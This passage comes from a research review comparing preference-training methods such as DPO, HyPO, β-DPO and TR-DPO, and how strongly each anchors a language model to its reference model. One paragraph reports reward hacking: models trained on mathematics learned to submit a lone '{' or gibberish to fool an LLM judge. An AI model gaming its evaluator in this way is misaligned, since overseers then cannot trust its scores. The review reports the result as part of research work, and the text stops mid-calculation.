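In the DPO version, p = σ(m) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the rater's choice, where m is β × (log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − log(π(B)/ρ(B))) for preferred answer A and rejected answer B. The reliability η is the estimated share of the rater's labels that are correct. The training loss for the pair is

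−w × log p − (1 − w) × log(1 − p)

and after each batch, the method moves every rater's η towards the average w of that rater's labels.

RE-PO nearly ignores a label that the model strongly contradicts, but does not train against it. Cao and colleagues say that a low w reverses the direction of training, but they do not work out the derivative of the loss, which suggests otherwise. Each pair pushes m upwards with force w − p, which is positive whenever η is above one half. With η at 0.9 and p at 0.01, w is 0.083 and the force is about 0.07, compared with 0.99 under plain DPO.

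RE-PO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. It also gained 3.0 and 4.4 points on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators. The gain depends on the starting value of η. For Mistral-7B, a value of 0.9 gave the 35.5% win rate, while the other three values Cao and colleagues tried gave about 31%. When Cho and colleagues retested RE-PO with one fixed recipe across many models and datasets, it won only 49.2% of comparisons with plain DPO.

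Their own method, PLC-DPO, can train against a label. It treats each pair as clean, flipped or tied, and starts from the same m, rescaled as z = (m − μ)/s, where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of m during training. Each state then gets a score:

- clean: c1 + z/τ1
- flipped: c2 − z/τ1
- tied: c3 − |z|/τ2

The constants c set the starting preference for each state, and the temperatures τ set how sharply the scores respond to z. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives three weights, q1, q2 and q3, and the corrected loss is

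−q1 × log σ(m) − q2 × log σ(−m) + q3 × log(1 + exp(|m|))

The first term reinforces the label, the second reverses it, and the third pulls m towards zero. With equal constants and both temperatures at 1, a pair one standard deviation below the mean is 79% flipped and about 11% each of the other two states. PLC-DPO blends this three-term loss with the ordinary DPO loss, and gives the three-term loss more weight when one state clearly dominates. Early in training, it uses only the ordinary DPO loss.

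Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO models trained on the same data, while the next-best method won 55.5%. On two fairly clean datasets, it performed about as well as DPO, winning 50.0% and 50.9% of comparisons. After Cho and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in those datasets, it won 72.3% and 69.5%. Its largest gains came on HH-Golden, to which no errors had been added, where it won 73% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the model. The flipped state, which reverses labels, contributed more than the tied state. In tests on a small model, removing the flipped state cut the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tied state cut it only to 57.6%. This suggests that reversing labels can help when a method selects them individually.

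### Whether the model confirms its own errors

PLC-DPO, the DPO version of RE-PO, and Selective DPO mostly check each rating against the other ratings rather than directly against the pretrained model, although none of the three papers draws this conclusion. In the first two methods, the new model is identical to the reference model when training begins, so m is zero for every pair, including conflict pairs, and only training on other ratings can move it. Selective DPO's held-out loss works in the same way. The pretrained model still affects how training on one pair carries over to another.

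If most raters prefer a confident tone, the model learns that preference, and the rare rating in favour of a hesitant but correct answer starts to look like the mistake. RE-PO can also be combined with losses that leave out the reference model, such as SimPO and CPO. With these losses, the starting model's probabilities affect w from the first step, and so do any errors it has. Cao and colleagues warn that RE-PO might trust wrong labels if the starting model is badly misaligned.

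Cho and colleagues tested whether PLC-DPO reinforces its own early mistakes. After they reversed 20% of the labels, the average flipped weight was 0.473 on the reversed pairs and 0.197 on the rest. A randomly chosen reversed pair had a higher weight than a randomly chosen unreversed pair 73.1% of the time. On 8,000 held-out pairs with their original labels, pairs whose labels conflicted with a separate reward model had a higher flipped weight than the others 77.9% of the time, by the same kind of comparison. Extending the initial period of ordinary DPO from 7% to 30% of training barely changed detection of reversed pairs, at 73.4%, and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. If PLC-DPO had been reinforcing early mistakes, the longer initial period should have improved detection more.

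Without the safeguards of the initial period and the confidence weighting, however, the small model's average win rate fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, slightly worse than plain DPO. The planted errors were scattered across the data, so the checks provide little evidence about errors that many raters share. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that m can be misleading when the model and its reference have the same systematic errors.

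Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, found a clear case of self-confirmation in supervised fine-tuning, where the data are example answers rather than ratings. An earlier method, DFT, weights each token in an example by the probability that the model in training gives it. Tokens that the model already favoured gained probability, which increased their weight, and they soon approached certainty while the least favoured fell towards zero. PriFT-prob takes the weight from a frozen copy of the model instead:

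loss = −Σ ρ(token) × log π(token)

where ρ is the frozen model's probability for each token of the example answer, given the text before it. PriFT-mass makes a yes-or-no choice. It keeps a token if that token and all those no more likely than it together hold at least half of the frozen model's probability. If four candidates have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it keeps the second (30 + 20 + 10 = 60%) and drops the third (30%).

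These are the averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy per attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 23.5% | 55.5% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7% | 68.6% |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7% | 69.6% |

DFT and PriFT-prob differ only in which model supplies the weights. PriFT-prob, which uses a frozen model, solved nearly 15 percentage points more of the problems within 16 attempts. The frozen model also had to be the original one. When Wang and colleagues trained the weighting model on 2,000 examples with DFT before freezing it, results on medical questions dropped substantially. This is a reason to take such weights from a model before fine-tuning, although the drop was smaller when that initial training used ordinary supervised fine-tuning instead of DFT.

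PriFT comes closest to putting the pretrained model's predictions ahead of the training data, and it does so even when those predictions are wrong. Wang and colleagues note that PriFT-prob can suppress important tokens in specialised fields, and they leave for future work the tasks where the pretrained model offers little support. Suppose the model gave "Luganville" 90% and "Port Vila" 5% for the capital of Vanuatu, treating each name as a single token. PriFT-mass would then drop "Port Vila" from the training example, so the model wouldn't learn the correction.

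## The case for letting human feedback override the pretrained model

Developers collect ratings because they want different answers from the ones the pretrained model gives. The model's probabilities reflect what people write, including their misconceptions, whereas ratings show what people want from an assistant. On this view, a conflict between the two is a reason to doubt the pretrained model. A rating that agrees with the model teaches it little, so most of the correction comes from conflict pairs, and a method that favors the pretrained model on those pairs discards the most useful feedback.

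The KL penalty also resists good changes as strongly as bad ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty does not depend on which answers are correct, so it limits how far a model moves but not in which direction.

Reference models often give more probability to the answer that the label rejects. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 scored. Before preference training, their version of Mistral-7B gave the preferred answer more probability in only 43.5% of held-out pairs, worse than chance. Suppose, as an illustration not taken from the paper, that 70% of the labels are right and that the model's errors are independent of the labels' errors. The model would then favour the better answer in only 34% of pairs, and the label would be right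 in 82% of the pairs where the two conflict.

The model's probabilities are biased against long answers, as explained earlier, so this doesn't mean that the model is less informative than a coin flip. The same bias probably makes the 82% too favorable to the labels, because a judge who picks an answer merely because it is longer will often make that mistake on a pair where the reference model disagrees.

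### Rankings that training seldom reverses

In 2024, Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of open models already trained on preferences, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the models scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On a dataset with several raters per pair, four of them scored between 40% and 42%, or 53% to 54% after a correction for length. According to Theorem 3.1 in their paper, perfect training would have brought these four models to at least 93% without the length correction, at the median of the β values tested.

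In the same study, by the time a model with 2.8 billion parameters began to overfit, DPO had reversed fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked in the wrong order. The training loss fell anyway, mostly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on UltraFeedback and measured a ranking accuracy of 55.9%.

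Weakening the anchor reverses more rankings. Liu and colleagues trained two models at several values of β and measured their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| β | Mistral-7B: ranking accuracy | Mistral-7B: win rate | Tulu-2-7B: ranking accuracy | Tulu-2-7B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 43.5% | 7.6% | 43.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 14.0% | 46.2% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 51.3% | 13.3% | 48.3% | 10.0% |
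| 0.02 | 54.4% | 16.1% | 53.6% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 12.4% | 68.0% | Output broke down |

The best β was between 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 that the developers of both models had used, which supports a weaker anchor. But ranking accuracy kept rising at settings where the answers were getting worse. Chen and colleagues also warn against using ranking accuracy to measure quality.

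### HyPO: ignoring the reference model when it disagrees

Yuan and colleagues trace the stubborn rankings to the way DPO weights each pair. The size of the update is proportional to

σ( −β × (current margin − reference margin) )

where the current margin is log π(A) − log π(B) for the model in training. This weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model improves on the reference model, even if the model still ranks the pair wrongly.

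In their example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the current margin has risen to −1. The model still gives the rejected answer 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. But its margin is now 2 higher than the reference model's, so the weight is σ(−2), or 0.119. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction".

Their method, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, makes a one-line change to the DPO loss, replacing the reference margin with

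max(0, reference margin)

On a conflict pair, HyPO counts the reference margin as zero. This raises the weight in the example about sixfold, to σ(1), or 0.731. On all other pairs, HyPO is identical to DPO.

The change also alters what training aims for. In the earlier example with a reference margin of −3, 70% of raters preferred the answer that the reference model favored less. At β = 0.5, the exact solution gives the raters' choice 21% under DPO and 84% under HyPO. HyPO in effect sets the discounting parameter to 0 on conflict pairs and leaves it at 1 elsewhere. This resembles test-then-pool, except that a single label is enough to discard the prior.

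In practice, the weight fades more slowly than the worked example suggests. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their direct comparison. With that β, the same two margins give a weight of 0.495, which has hardly faded. For the weight to fall to 0.119, the margins would have to be −300 and −100. Log-probabilities can differ that much when one answer is hundreds of tokens longer, so HyPO may largely be correcting the reference model's bias against longer answers.

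In that comparison, both methods started from the same Llama-3-8B model and used the same data and settings. HyPO raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4% and won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons with DPO. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.9% to 28.5%, or from 24.3% to 28.8% after correcting for length. The smaller gain after the correction suggests that longer answers account for some of the improvement.

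Yuan and colleagues also report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, but that version of HyPO also uses a stronger reference model and requires the preferred answer to lead by an extra fixed margin. In their tests on two Llama-3 models, the one-line change alone produced about half of the total gain.

The change is still needed with a stronger reference model. Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins on UltraFeedback for a base model, a supervised fine-tuned model, and a preference-trained model. The stronger models had fewer conflict pairs, meaning pairs with a negative margin, but the preference-trained model still had a negative margin on about 45% of pairs.

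### Training without a reference model

Some methods remove the reference model from the loss. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and trains the model to raise the preferred answer's average above the other's by a set margin. ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced the same year, combines a comparison of the two answers with ordinary training on the preferred one. Neither method penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, though training still begins from the pretrained weights.

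In Yuan and colleagues' tests, SimPO beat DPO on all four models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length. On Llama-3-8B, SimPO scored 30.7%, compared with 28.8% for HyPO without its two additions and 34.7% for full HyPO.

SimPO changes several things at once, so its success does not show that the reference model was the problem. Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner test by deleting only the reference terms from the DPO loss. With the best β for each version, ranking accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.7%, but the win rate fell from 16.3% to 12.8% and the answers became twice as long.

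They also found that ORPO's reported advantage over DPO disappeared once they tuned β. ORPO's score of 14.7% beat a DPO model trained at β = 0.1 but not their own DPO model, trained at β = 0.01. These results favour a weak anchor over none. But Yuan and colleagues tried both values of β for DPO and SimPO still beat it, so a poorly chosen β does not explain every success of the methods without a reference model.

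### Rewards that a program can check

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for long chains of reasoning, omits it because the model has to move far from its starting point. Its reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and −1 if it does not. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) describes a medical model whose main training had no KL penalty.

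*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains why a checkable reward makes dropping the penalty safer. One reason for the penalty is to keep the model close to text that the reward model can score reliably, but a program that compares the final answer with a known solution is no less accurate when the surrounding text is unfamiliar. Dropping the penalty also avoids running a second model during training.

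When the reward is right, the anchor can do harm by keeping correct outputs rare. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, applies the exact solution to a reward of 1 for correct outputs and 0 for the rest. Training then adds 1/β to the log-odds of a correct output, whatever the prompt. With β at 0.1, the success rate on a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time rises to 99.6%, but on one that it solves once in a million attempts, the rate reaches only 2%. (These percentages are this report's calculations.)

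*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) shows the risk of using a less reliable checker. Models trained on mathematics learned to submit a single character, such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish to fool the language model that judged their answers. Training with a rule-based checker remained stable.

A human rating on a conflict pair is more like that judge's verdict than a program's output. The success of training without a KL penalty therefore supports overriding the pretrained model mainly on questions whose answers can be checked automatically. A developer who could check the capital of Vanuatu that way would not need to ask raters.

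### Preference collapse

On questions of taste there may be no correct answer to check, and a model should arguably reflect how opinion divides. The KL penalty prevents this even if the reward describes people's preferences perfectly, according to Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Suppose that a share q of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that the reference model gives A a share p of the probability it gives to the two. At β = 1, the best model gives A

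p × q / ( p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) )

This equals q only when p is one half. If 70% of people prefer A and the reference model gives it 90%, the result is 95%, and the minority's share shrinks from 30% to 5%. If the reference model gives A only 10%, the result is 21%, so the answer most people prefer becomes the less likely one. An answer that 30% of people prefer, but to which the reference model gives 1%, ends up with 0.4%. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse. These distortions arise because the reference model already favors one answer, and they appear even at β = 1, so they are separate from Slocum and colleagues' objection that a small β exaggerates the majority.

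Such tilts are common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt from Llama-2-7B, the reference model's probability shares for the answers were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were spread more evenly. They suspect that differences in answer length explain the extreme shares. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures of distance in the same family does not remove the tilt, and stopping training early only reduces it.

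Removing the penalty would not protect minorities either, because even a 51% majority would then get its answer every time. Xiao and colleagues prove that the objective must reward entropy with a weight of exactly 1 to reproduce the share of people who prefer each answer. In the split objective described earlier, this means t = 1 and a = 0, so the objective no longer includes the reference model.

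Without the reference model, OPT-1.3B, a small language model, produced unreadable text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. As with the split objective, little stops a model from producing meaningless strings when there is no reference model. The larger Llama-2-7B did much better, with a perplexity of 7.15, compared with 5.48 under the KL penalty.

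Xiao and colleagues therefore brought the reference model back in a smaller role. Their method applies only the entropy term to answers whose reference probability is above a threshold, and the usual KL penalty to those below it. In effect, the reference model is used to separate language from gibberish, and the raters' preferences determine the choice among readable answers. With this method, the average divergence from the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

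This division of roles is more convincing than discarding the reference model, because it keeps what pretraining teaches most reliably. But Xiao and colleagues intend it only for prompts without a single correct answer. On a factual question, a model that gave each answer as often as the raters chose it would name Luganville as often as they do.

### Choosing a different reference model

A developer who distrusts the prior can also replace it. Liu and colleagues trained the same model but used a stronger one as the reference. For Mistral-7B, switching to an instruction-tuned reference from the same family raised the best win rate from 16.3% to 20.3%. That gain is about as large as the gap between the best and worst win rates they found when varying β from 0.005 to 0.1. The best β also rose from 0.01 to 1, so the better prior worked best with a much stronger constraint keeping the trained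 model close to it.

The new reference model has to suit the model being trained. Mistral-7B scored only 15.4% with the far more capable Llama-3-70B-Instruct as its reference. The same reference raised the best score of Tulu-2-7B, which descends from an earlier Llama model, from 10.5% to 11.2%. The Mistral reference lowered it to 7.9%, below Tulu's score before any preference training. It is also unclear how much the ratings contributed to Mistral-7B's gain, since its new reference model scored 20.6% by itself.

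*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) studied reference models that have lost rare answers, which can happen when developers distill a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it. The KL penalty discourages these answers most, and the model being fine-tuned rarely produces them, so it has few chances to earn a reward for them.

One study compared preference training before and after distillation, first on artificial data with a known set of rare outcomes and then on small language models. Preference training before distillation gave higher rewards at nearly every β on the artificial data, and also in the language models. But it also meant training a larger model, with 360 million parameters instead of 135 million, so the answers lost in distillation may not explain the whole difference.

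### Stability and mistaken labels

Defenders of the anchor reply that weakening it also removes something the model needs to keep working. Chen and colleagues tested this with the version of DPO that multiplies the reference margin by γ. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the trained models stayed close to their starting weights, but when the models moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising and win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the preference margins too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. Liu and colleagues found that the token that ends an answer lost more probability as β fell, which helps explain why weakly anchored models wrote longer answers.

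Reliable rewards do not prevent such side effects. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained only on rule-based rewards, mixed languages in its answers. Its developers added supervised and preference training to the next version. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models for chat after they had learned mathematics. Without a KL penalty, the models improved at chat but became much worse at mathematics. A modified penalty gave similar chat results and preserved much more of their mathematical ability.

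A light penalty for departing from the pretrained model may hinder fine-tuning only slightly. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) found that image generators trained with a suitable KL penalty reached the same reward as those trained without one, though more slowly, and kept their image quality and variety. *HuatuoGPT-3* reports a small test with two weak KL penalties in which a model learned an unfamiliar phrase from a teacher model within eight training steps, with the phrase's average log-probability rising from −6.97 to −0.04.

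Methods other than a KL penalty can also provide stability. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared three strengths of KL penalty with mixing ordinary text into reinforcement learning on mathematics. Mixing in text gave a better combination of mathematical skill and retained general knowledge than any of the three penalties.

The harder objection is that these methods assume the label is right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify errors when the reference model correctly disagrees with a wrong label. In the Vanuatu pair, for example, HyPO would erase the model's modest but correct preference for Port Vila. In the earlier illustration, HyPO would strengthen the wrong answer in the 63% of conflicts where the model was right.

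The benchmark results cannot settle this. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and a GPT-4 model also judges AlpacaEval 2, so a method that follows the labels more closely should score better there even when the labels and the judge share a mistake. Yuan and colleagues also tested general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and found that HyPO did at least as well as the methods they compared it with. This makes widespread damage unlikely, but the tests do not separately measure the effect of conflict pairs with wrong labels, where HyPO should do the most harm.

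## The case for letting measured disagreement set the anchor's strength

If the reference model is right about some questions and the raters are right about others, no single anchor strength β suits both. Supporters of an adaptive anchor want its strength to depend on the evidence, as in dynamic borrowing, which gives earlier data less weight when new data contradict them. Several training methods already change β or the reference model during training, but most don't do so in response to conflict between the reference model and the ratings.

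The best argument for adapting β is that a fixed β can have a narrow useful range. In the sweep by Liu and colleagues, the β that gave Mistral-7B its best score left Tulu-2-7B worse than before preference training.

In the same sweep, DPO's implied reward ranked 72% to 77% of Mistral-7B's held-out pairs correctly at every β from 0.1 to 0.005, while the model's own ranking accuracy rose by 21 points as β fell. The models had learned about as much from the ratings at each setting, but a strong anchor limited how much that learning changed their own rankings. A small β also produced extreme changes in the probabilities of more tokens, which Liu and colleagues think made the models unstable. Lowering a single β loosens the anchor on every token, including tokens that no rater objected to.

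### Holding the total movement at a target

The oldest adaptive rule comes from Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments, and *ClaHF* (2026) still uses it to train text classifiers. The developer picks a target for the KL divergence. A controller raises β when the model has moved further than the target and lowers it when the model has moved less.

This rule has no close equivalent in medical statistics, and it can do the opposite of dynamic borrowing. In the earlier example, raising Luganville's probability to 80% produced a divergence of 0.33 from a start of 40%, but 3.19 from a start of 1%. With a target divergence of 1, the controller would loosen the anchor in the mild conflict and tighten it in the severe one.

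### Two rules that change β in opposite directions

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, first tested whether the best β depends on the data. They made a second version of Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human-rated dialogues, by replacing each rejected answer with one from a small Pythia model, which widened the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut Pythia-1.4B's win rate from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, but raising β helped on the wide-gap pairs.

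Their method estimates the gap during training from M, the implied reward margin that RE-PO and PLC-DPO also use, which shows how far training has moved the model towards the rater's choice. It then sets one β for each batch of pairs:

β = β0 × ( 1 + α × (average M in the batch − M0) )

Here β0 is the starting value, usually 0.1, M0 is a running average of M, and α controls how strongly β responds. With β0 at 0.1 and α at 0.5, a batch whose average M is 0.4 above M0 gets a β of 0.12, and one that is 0.4 below gets 0.08. A filter also keeps 80% of each batch, favouring pairs with M close to M0.

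With GPT-4 as the judge, β-DPO raised Pythia-2.8B's win rate on Anthropic-HH from 51.5% to 57.1%. Changing β alone raised it to 55.2%, and filtering alone raised it to 53.4%. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.0% to 23.6% for Mistral-7B and from 40.4% to 43.4% for Llama-3-8B.

The closest statistical method is the elastic prior, which widens as old and new data disagree. β-DPO similarly loosens the anchor when the model agrees less with the labels. But M starts at zero for every pair, as in RE-PO, so it doesn't measure the reference model's original preferences. β-DPO also averages M over a batch, so it can't adjust the anchor for a single question. When Wu and colleagues gave each pair its own β, on a dataset with 40% wide-gap pairs, the win rate was 16.8%, compared with 29.2% for plain DPO and 34.9% for the batch version.

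β-DPO also rests on two readings of a low margin that are hard to reconcile. The formula treats a low margin as the sign of an informative pair and loosens the anchor. Yet when Wu and colleagues removed the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps, results improved, and they concluded that those pairs were especially likely to have reversed labels.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, do set β pair by pair. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the model's current margin, log π(A) − log π(B), would differ if training had used a slightly different β. To imitate a smaller β, it shifts the model's token scores a little further from the reference model's, and to imitate a larger β, a little closer. It then chooses

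- β / (1 + ε), if the margin grows as β falls
- β / (1 − ε), if the margin grows as β rises
- the current β otherwise.

The average β across the batch becomes the starting value for the next one.

The exact solution from earlier makes this rule easier to interpret, although Lee and colleagues do not give the simplification. For whole answers, the estimated margin is

reference margin + λ × (current margin − reference margin)

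with λ = 1 + ε for the smaller β and 1 − ε for the larger. The margin therefore grows as β falls whenever the current margin exceeds the reference margin, which is the same as M being positive. (Working token by token makes this approximate.) So ε-DPO loosens the anchor on pairs where training has moved the model towards the rater's choice and tightens it where training has moved the model away. Lee and colleagues' measurements fit this, and they note that the decisions are the opposite of β-DPO's.

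Opposite rules can both help partly because β has two effects in the DPO loss. It sets how far the margin must move to account for a label, and it multiplies the update weight that HyPO was designed to correct. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 halves the first update on a pair, and updates stay weaker until the margin has moved by about 17.6, which is a huge change for a short answer. The stronger anchor that ε-DPO puts on a contested pair may therefore make the model learn the label faster. Lee and colleagues likewise describe the method as strengthening the training signal on confusing examples.

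The closest statistical counterpart to ε-DPO is the FDA draft's sensitivity analysis, which examines how the results would change with more or less borrowing. A company reports that analysis after the trial, whereas ε-DPO uses its own check to choose the next β.

### Moving the reference model

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski et al., 2024) keeps β unchanged and updates the reference model instead. The soft version of its method, trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), blends the current model's weights into the reference model at every step, while the hard version copies the current model into the reference after a set number of steps. Both follow a schedule that doesn't depend on the ratings.

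DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, which shifts probability to text that nobody rated. As the margin M grows, the loss flattens, and training may then struggle to reverse the shift. Copying the current model into the reference is meant to fix this by returning M to zero, where the loss is steeper.

After supervised fine-tuning, a Llama-3-8B base model trained with DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.7% for the hard version and 27.3% for the soft version. Results on the smaller Pythia models were mixed. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the soft version lost to DPO more often than it won on both dialogue and summaries.

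A moving reference weakens the anchor to the original model even when β stays the same. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that, if every round of training reaches its exact solution, resetting the reference after each round produces the same model in round i as keeping the original reference and using β/i. In the Vanuatu example with β at 5, the probability of the wrong answer, Luganville, is 45% after one round, just under 50% after two, and 55% after three. The anchor initially protects the right answer but no longer does by the third round, even though no ratings have been added.

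TR-DPO's resets most closely resemble sequential updating in statistics, where the posterior from one batch of data becomes the prior for the next. That is sound when every batch is new, but TR-DPO trains on a fixed set of ratings, so each reset in effect counts the same ratings again.

In practice, resets do more than lower β. In the same study, reducing β to β/i while keeping the original reference gave notably better results than a fixed β, but still worse results than resets. The study's explanation is that resets keep the model near the good region it reached in the previous round.

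A moving reference makes the most sense when the ratings change over time. *ATLAS* (2026) analyses a simplified problem with drifting preferences. With a fixed reference, the total loss relative to the best choices can grow in proportion to time, while regular updates can make it grow more slowly. Its training method checks each proposed reference and can reject it, but the proof leaves out this check. In *ADPO* (2025), a reference updated every five epochs beat a fixed one by 5% to 11% in three of four noisy scenarios. The fixed reference did slightly better when the test data differed from the training data.

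Lee and colleagues put the adaptive methods side by side for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | Not reported |
| TR-DPO, hard updates | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| TR-DPO, soft updates | 43.5% | 34.7% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 36.7% |

They took the other methods' results from earlier papers, so small differences mean little. On Mistral-7B, for example, plain DPO scored 26.8% in their comparison, above the 23.6% that Wu and colleagues reported for β-DPO.

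Researchers also disagree on whether TR-DPO's answers justify its extra movement away from the starting model. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied β on Pythia-2.8B and found that, once the models had moved far from the starting model, TR-DPO gave better answers than DPO at the same distance. Lee and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B at four values of β and found that TR-DPO moved further than DPO or ε-DPO but could not match ε-DPO's performance at the same distance.

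### Letting the reward decide

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, set the strength separately for every answer that the model produces:

coefficient = β0 − A

The advantage A is how far an answer's reward lies above the average for the same prompt. The language experiments limited A to between −0.04 and 0.04 and set β0 to 0.04, so the penalty coefficient ranged from 0 to 0.08. Since GRPO normally divides advantages by their standard deviation, most answers would hit one of these limits. In effect, the penalty disappears for answers that score above average and doubles for those below.

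The best evidence comes from questions about audio clips, with rewards based on checkable answers. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 76.0% on the MMAU benchmark when measured disagreement set the anchor's strength, compared with 74.2% for GRPO with a fixed β. On a text task, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters finished with about five times the reward that GRPO achieved, but the reward model that scored it had also been used to train it. In image generation, the method made Stable Diffusion 3's pictures match their prompts better than a fixed penalty did, without reducing variety, but the match was again measured by the training reward.

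No statistical method for borrowing data from an earlier trial weights that trial by how good the new results are. A statistician who did this would discount the earlier trial when today's patients did well and rely on it when they did badly, whether or not the two trials agreed. A penalty that depends on reward behaves the same way. If the reward model scores "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" above the correct answer, the penalty disappears for the false answer and doubles for the correct one.

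*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty with corrections. The reference model reads the question and the trained model's answer, then repeats the answer if it is sound or makes the smallest change that would fix it. If the corrected version gets a higher reward, the trained model learns from it by ordinary supervised training. Otherwise the correction has no effect. The corrections therefore affect training less as the trained model improves, and later in training the reference model improved fewer than 10% of answers.

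Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct averaged 33.0% on four Python benchmarks with this method, compared with 29.3% for DAPO and 25.2% before training. Training took 48% longer. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the reward kept rising with the refiner, levelled off with a KL penalty, and collapsed with neither. Ma and colleagues had raised the learning rate until training with the default KL penalty began to fail, so the test was harder for the penalty than ordinary training would be.

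The refiner loosely resembles test-then-pool, since each correction is either used or discarded. But that choice depends only on the reward, even when the reward conflicts with the reference model. This is a strength when the reward comes from program tests. But if a reward model gives higher scores to a confident tone, a correction to "maybe Port Vila" would score lower and be discarded.

### Loosening the anchor over time

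*ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) lowered the KL penalty linearly to zero over a preset number of steps. The evidence comes from simulated robot control, where a controller learned first from recorded data and then from practice. In the three tasks used to compare schedules, performance collapsed early if the penalty was absent from the start. A permanent penalty reduced the collapse but could limit later improvement. The declining penalty most consistently balanced early stability with later improvement.

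The declining penalty prevented much more damage when the pretrained controller was good than when it was poor. This is consistent with Cho and colleagues' theory, in which part of the performance lost to anchoring is the number of anchored steps multiplied by the gap between the pretrained controller and the best possible one. Training should therefore stop anchoring to a weak controller sooner. Their schedule doesn't measure that gap, and they leave schedules that respond to results during training for future work.

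Annealing β is closest to ordinary Bayesian updating, in which a prior matters less as data accumulate. A robot collects new evidence about what works as it practises, but a language model gets none from training longer on the same ratings. The number of training steps is therefore a poor guide to how far β should fall.

### A robust mixture for preference training

None of these methods compares how well the reference model and a rival explanation predict the ratings. A comparison of this kind changes the weight in the robust MAP prior. The adaptation below makes that comparison, but it is this report's own proposal and has not been tested.

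The reference model first has to predict labels. For each pair, let

P(rater prefers A) = σ( c × reference margin )

and fit c on separate ratings, preferably after correcting for length. With c at 1, a margin of −3 would give the rater's choice only 4.7%, which treats a difference in wording or length as near-certainty about quality. With c at 0.28, it gives 30%. The flat alternative gives every label 50%.

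Next, group the ratings by topic and give the reference model a starting weight w in each group. After n labels, to which the reference-based predictor gave probabilities p1 to pn, the weight becomes

w_new = w × p1 × … × pn / ( w × p1 × … × pn + (1 − w) × 0.5^n )

Suppose w starts at 0.8 and the predictor gave each of five labels a probability of 0.3. Then

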